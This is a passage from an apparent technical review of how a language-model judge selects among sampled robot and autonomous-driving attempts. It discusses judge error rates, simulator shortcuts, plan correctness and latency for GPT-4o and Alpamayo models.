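If the judge approves 90% of good attempts ($s = 0.9$) and 10% of bad ones ($f = 0.1$), then 79% of approved attempts are good when 30% of all attempts are good, but only 32% when 5% are. Sampling more attempts raises the chance that the judge approves at least one, but not the chance that an approved attempt is good. Wu and colleagues report that GPT-4o has trouble telling whether the gripper is touching an object, and that it does worse when one object hides another.

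Wu and colleagues' simulator also makes prediction easy. After the judge approves an attempt, the software sets every copy to the state in which that attempt ended, so the predicted outcome is always the real one. A physical robot would need a learned model of the world or a detailed digital copy of its surroundings, and they didn't test either. They also didn't test a version in which the judge gets the user's instruction instead of the planner's written step, so they can't rule out that some of the gain comes from discarding failed attempts, whether or not the text guided the choice.

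Selection helps only if the text is right, which is a further difficulty for driving. In the robot study, the planner trained on the smallest dataset wrote plans that were 100% correct on familiar tasks, whereas Yu and colleagues rejected a third of Alpamayo 1.5's traces. Choosing the trajectory that best fits a mistaken sentence would make the car follow the mistake more closely. With a vague sentence such as "Proceed with caution", the first trajectory would pass and selection would have no effect.

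The robot's average computing time per step of movement rose from 147 ms with one attempt to 347 ms with ten. These averages are presumably small because one GPT-4o query covers many steps, but each query takes 7 to 10 seconds. A car at 10 m/s would travel at least 70 m while it waited. Alpamayo-R1 takes 99 ms to produce its text and trajectory, against a typical limit of 100 ms for real-time driving. The trajectory takes only 8.75 ms of that, so generating several candidates would add fairly little time, and a fixed rule could compare them with the text almost instantly. A small critic like Pinocchio might also be fast enough, but Foutter and colleagues used it only in training and don't report its speed.
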